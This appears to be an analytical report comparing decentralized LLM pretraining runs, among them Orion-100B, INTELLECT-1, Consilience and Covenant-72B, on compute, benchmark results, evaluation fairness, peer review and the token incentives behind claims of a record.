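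The planned successor has 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active for each token. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of its description posted by the Hugging Face user greyAll, presents it as an untrained starting point with random weights.

### Gensyn

Gensyn's best-known training system, RL Swarm, lets participants improve existing models together through reinforcement learning. In November 2025 it added CodeZero, a version for programming tasks, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026). The models are small. One participant's Hugging Face page lists versions of Qwen and DeepSeek models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, all of which other companies had pretrained.

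Gensyn's research is more relevant to pretraining. The company has published Verde, a system for verifying machine learning work on untrusted computers, which relies on "reproducible operators". If these make honest machines produce identical results, they would remove the rounding problem that Nous ran into. Gensyn has also worked on pipelines that can skip layers to keep running when machines are slow or fail, which IOTA also has to deal with.

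But Gensyn seems to have moved away from pretraining. Its current home page, *machines that predict the future*, describes prediction as the company's mission. Most of its announcements in 2026 concern prediction markets and tools for running AI, and none is about a pretraining run.

### How the runs compare

| | Orion-100B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100B | 10B | 40B | 72B |
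| Tokens | 1.1B | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.011 | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Hardware | 48 A100s | Up to 112 H100s | Servers of Nvidia's DGX class | Up to 20 peers per round, each with at least 8 B200s |
| Access | Rented by Macrocosmos | Whitelisted | Whitelisted | Permissionless |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but received by far the least training. INTELLECT-1 used about 90 times as much compute and Covenant-72B about 720 times as much. Pluralis's Agora is closer in method because it also used a pipeline. It has less than a tenth of Orion's parameters but received nearly 40 times the compute.

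At Orion's reported speed of 9,000 tokens per second, processing Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take nearly four years, or about 4.7 years with pauses for synchronizing. Covenant-72B processed an estimated 157,000 tokens per second, based on its batch sizes and average number of contributors, and needed roughly 80 days of continuous training.

Nearly all of the 720-fold difference comes from more hardware and longer training. Covenant-72B's hardware had about 20 times the peak computing speed of Orion's, and it trained for over 30 times as long, at a similar MFU. Orion's total is small because Macrocosmos has not yet paid for a full training run, so it isn't evidence that the pipeline is inefficient.

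Orion may not hold the record even by parameter count. 0G's *DiLoCoX*, a company blog post, describes a 107-billion-parameter model trained over 1 Gbps connections, in work 0G published in June 2025. Cruz claims only that IOTA is the first system to make training at this scale over the internet economically attractive. That claim depends on the cost comparison, which is close at best.

### The gap to the frontier

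In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs, at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Covenant-72B used no more compute than that, so its completion did not narrow the gap. If frontier models then used around 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Orion-100B used about 900,000 times less.

Epoch AI also estimated the speed of Templar's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. That looks much too high for Covenant-72B. Twenty peers with eight B200s each have a combined peak of only 3.6 × 10¹⁷ in 16-bit arithmetic, and the run's batch sizes imply an actual speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, the run was over 4,000 times slower than the data center. Epoch AI may have counted other hardware on the network, or used the network's theoretical peak.

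Enough hardware exists to close some of this gap. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers hold less than 2% of all AI computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

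Decentralized training runs have not kept growing at their earlier rate so far in 2026. At 20-fold growth a year, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by December. No larger run appears to have been completed since Covenant-72B, which leaves the field about 20 times below that trend. If frontier training has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest frontier runs now use several thousand times as much compute as the largest decentralized run.

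## How good are the resulting models, and who has checked?

The best comparison of these models comes from Covenant AI, which put its own model and several others through the same seven tests with the same software. One of them is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics, where guessing gives 25%. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and WinoGrande asks which noun a pronoun refers to. Lidin and colleagues report these scores, in percent, for models that saw no worked examples first:

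| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average of all seven | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

The open research project LLM360 trained K2 and Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B, both in ordinary data centers. Covenant-72B scored far higher than the other two decentralized models. It beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests and trailed on five. K2 is the closest match in training compute, with about 14% more than Covenant-72B, and their average scores are level.

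### Is the comparison fair?

Covenant AI reported an MMLU score of 32.7 for INTELLECT-1, a rival's model, so the low figure needs checking. Prime Intellect reported 37.5, but it gave the model five worked examples. Both companies also tested Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which likewise scored higher with examples. INTELLECT-1 trailed LLaMA-2-7B by 7.8 points in Prime Intellect's tests and by 9.0 in Covenant AI's. The two gaps are close enough that Covenant AI seems to have treated INTELLECT-1 fairly.

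Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, but Nous Research had stopped the run at 6% of its planned length. Falcon-7B, which was trained conventionally on 1.5 trillion tokens, also scored close to chance in Prime Intellect's tests, at 26.2. Consilience's result on ARC-Easy, a simpler science test, is harder to explain. It trailed LLaMA-2-7B by 18 points, although it used more than three times the training compute. The data may be part of the reason, since Nous later looked for a better mix.

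Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU depends on the last 1.3% of its training. In this final phase, Covenant AI lowered the learning rate and switched from web text to a mixture that included about 27% instruction data, meaning examples of requests with good answers. Lidin and colleagues give the scores before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 |
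| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 |

Without this phase, Covenant-72B would have trailed both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU. Ending pretraining on better data is common, and Prime Intellect did it with INTELLECT-1, but without instruction data. Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-1 on instructions, partly using the outputs of a much larger Meta model, which raised its MMLU score from 37.5 to 49.9. That is still well below Covenant-72B's score, so the final phase explains only part of the gap between the two models.

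Better web text probably helped more. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text came from DCLM, a heavily filtered dataset released in 2024, a year after LLaMA-2. DCLM's creators reported that a 7-billion-parameter model, trained conventionally on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU with five examples, using less than a quarter of Covenant-72B's compute. Covenant-72B therefore owes much of its parity with LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU to better data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data, training recipes and token budgets leave their comparison "not fully controlled".

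LLaMA-2 was also an old standard by the time Covenant-72B came out in March 2026. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, an open model of the same size, in September 2024 and reported a score of 86.1 on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, about 16 times as many as Covenant AI used, so the gap reflects the two projects' resources more than the effect of training over the internet. Open models have improved a great deal since Qwen2.5-72B came out.

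Covenant AI also made a chat version, with mixed results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 26.3%, against 19.1% and 10.7% for the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 63.9%, below K2's 79.0%. It also scored below both models on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its largest lead was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where it scored 64.7% against LLaMA-2-70B's 40.7%. That lead may be inflated, because Covenant AI ran the LLaMA-2 chat models without the conversation format that Meta had trained them to expect.

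### How much quality does the training method cost?

The benchmark table cannot answer this, because the models differ in too many other ways. A controlled experiment trains the same model on the same data and changes only the method. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, did this for SparseLoCo, Templar's training method. They used a 512-million-parameter model, 10 billion tokens and eight participants. Lower loss is better:

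| Method | Share of values sent | Synchronizations | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (AdamW) | 100% | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 2.79 |
| DeMo | 3.12% | 2,445 | 2.86 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 2.83 |

SparseLoCo's perplexity was about 1% higher than that of conventional training with the milder compression and about 10% higher with the heavier compression. Covenant-72B's setting, 1.56%, lies between the two, but its participants synchronized half as often as those in the experiment. The largest model in the paper had 2 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how much the method reduced quality at 72 billion.

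DeMo, the optimizer from which Nous Research developed DisTrO, did worse in another group's test than in its inventors' own. *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about the same loss and accuracy as conventional training on models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, with up to 85 times less data sent per GPU. Sarfi and colleagues, most of whom work at or with Covenant AI, found a perplexity about 15% higher. In their test, DeMo also did worse when it sent more data, which is odd and may mean that their settings did not suit it.

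### Orion-100B and Teutonic-I

Cruz gives no benchmark scores for Orion-100B, only a loss curve and speed measurements. The run's 1.1 billion tokens were far too few to produce a useful model of this size, and Orion would almost certainly score close to chance on MMLU. Cruz presents the run as a test of viability, so leaving out benchmarks was reasonable, but without them Orion cannot support any claim about model quality.

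Teutonic-I, the 8.6-billion-parameter winner of the contest that replaced Templar's work on Subnet 3, has high scores that are hard to verify. According to dendriteholdings, it scored 75.3 on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B, and averaged 62.3 over 11 tests, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B. The same source warns that nobody has independently reproduced these results, and it omits the test settings. The release also lacks the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, so outsiders cannot run the model from the published files alone.

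The description does not name the 12 datasets used in the contest or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions. Miners earned rewards for predicting ordinary text better, so they had no direct reason to train on benchmark questions. But they chose their own training data, which could have included some.

The Teutonic-I description provides some support for Covenant AI's table. It lists scores for Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience on the same seven tests, and 20 of the 21 match the table after rounding. It also gives an extra decimal place and results for four more tests, so whoever compiled the scores probably reran the models or had Covenant AI's unrounded results. A rerun would be a check by people with little reason to flatter Covenant AI, which had left Bittensor after a public quarrel with Jacob Steeves, who co-wrote Teutonic-I.

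### Outside assessments

Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model that Alibaba trained with similar compute at around the same time, scores about the same. This suggests that decentralization wasted little of INTELLECT-1's compute, although the comparison is rough because the Qwen model is specialized and has less than a sixth of the parameters. Epoch AI used scores reported by the developers and did not run its own tests. Researchers from Prime Intellect and the Covenant-72B team commented on Epoch AI's article before publication.

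The article does not discuss Macrocosmos or Gensyn, and it came out about six months before Orion-100B. No outside group appears to have evaluated Orion since. Gensyn has no large pretrained model of its own to evaluate.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed Covenant-72B shortly after its release in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026). He calls it "a meaningful win" for distributed training and judges that it matches LLaMA-2. He writes that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026". He says the run mostly demonstrates that this kind of training can produce "non-trivial models that have vague utility". The run used perhaps 160 chips, while frontier models use tens to hundreds of thousands. Clark can imagine models trained this way running on people's own devices while proprietary ones dominate the cloud.

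Clark's assessment is sober, and he has no obvious stake in Bittensor. But the scores he discusses come from Covenant AI's paper, so his assessment doesn't confirm them.

### What each project has released

| | Published method | Released | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrocosmos | Papers on IOTA and ResBM | No Orion weights found | None found |
| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-1 technical report | Weights and training code | None found |
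| Nous Research | DeMo paper | Consilience weights and DeMo code | DeMo at ICLR 2026 |
| Templar | Papers on SparseLoCo, Gauntlet and Covenant-72B | Weights and code | Gauntlet in conference proceedings |

Released weights matter most for checking quality, because anyone with suitable GPUs can rerun the benchmarks. Covenant AI released checkpoints from during and after pretraining under a license that allows free reuse. Lidin and colleagues also list the exact versions of their testing software. The Psyche Foundation, which hosts the models from Nous's network, has published three checkpoints of Consilience. bloc97's *DeMo* repository on GitHub contains the optimizer, the configuration files and instructions for repeating the DeMo paper's experiments on 64 GPUs.

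DeMo has been through the most demanding review. Peng and colleagues published it at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper tested the optimizer on models of up to 1 billion parameters, so the review did not cover the 40-billion-parameter Consilience run. Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues build on DeMo in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, which combines its treatment of momentum with less frequent synchronization.

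Templar's peer-review record is less clear. The NeurIPS 2025 website lists the Gauntlet paper, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, and *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, an earlier version of Sarfi and colleagues' paper. But the site also lists workshop papers, which usually get a lighter review than main-conference papers. A version of the SparseLoCo paper dated July 2026 is still labeled "Preprint". The Gauntlet paper did appear in the proceedings of a smaller conference on distributed AI in 2025. Its experiment was a live run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, about a sixtieth the size of Covenant-72B.

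Macrocosmos published its IOTA design itself, in the primer by Quinque and colleagues. The April 2026 version of the ResBM paper by Aboudib and colleagues names no conference or journal. Reviewers would probably have questioned its main comparison because the compressed and uncompressed models used different optimizers. Aboudib and colleagues say preliminary experiments on larger models gave similar results, but leave those experiments for later work.

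Nobody appears to have independently repeated any of the large runs. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour for a machine with eight B200s, the machines whose work counted toward Covenant-72B would cost about $1.6 million to rent for the same length of time. Rerunning the benchmarks on released weights would cost a small fraction of that.

### What can the blockchain prove?

Bittensor's public ledger records which accounts registered on a subnet and what the network paid them. Lidin and colleagues used these records to count at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B. They call this a lower bound because they counted each account identifier once, and an identifier can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several identifiers, so the number of independent participants could be lower than 70.

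The ledger contains much less about the training itself, because participants kept their updates in ordinary cloud storage. A payment shows only that the validator gave a participant's updates a good score. Such scores are evidence that useful training took place, but they cannot show what text a participant used or whether the finished model can answer questions in law or physics.

For Orion-100B, payment records could not confirm even who took part, because Macrocosmos rented all the machines itself.

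### Who gains from a record?

Bittensor pays the teams and miners on its subnets in tokens, so they gain if good news raises the token's price. The price can react strongly to news about a single project, as it did when Covenant AI left. According to BlockEden.xyz, the plan to train a 1-trillion-parameter model on Subnet 3 was timed to coincide with a US regulator's review of a proposed fund for Bittensor's token. BlockEden.xyz is a blockchain company, so this is weak evidence of motive, but it shows how closely people in the industry connect training records with investment.

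Crypto news sites have a similar interest, since many of their readers probably own the tokens. TAO Daily wrote that Orion-100B beats Covenant-72B "across every meaningful dimension". It compared the two on parameter count, the price of taking part, the price of one copy of the model and the barrier to entry. It mentioned later that Orion was trained on 1.1 billion tokens but did not compare this with Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion, and it did not report how well either model performs.

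Coverage can also make one estimate look like several endorsements. In December 2025 Epoch AI called Templar's network the largest active one it had found. It had estimated only the network's speed, and Covenant-72B was still in training. Clark wrote about the finding soon afterward, and Steeves shared the news on X on January 5, 2026. TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network* (2026) then presented it as a turning point for the field.
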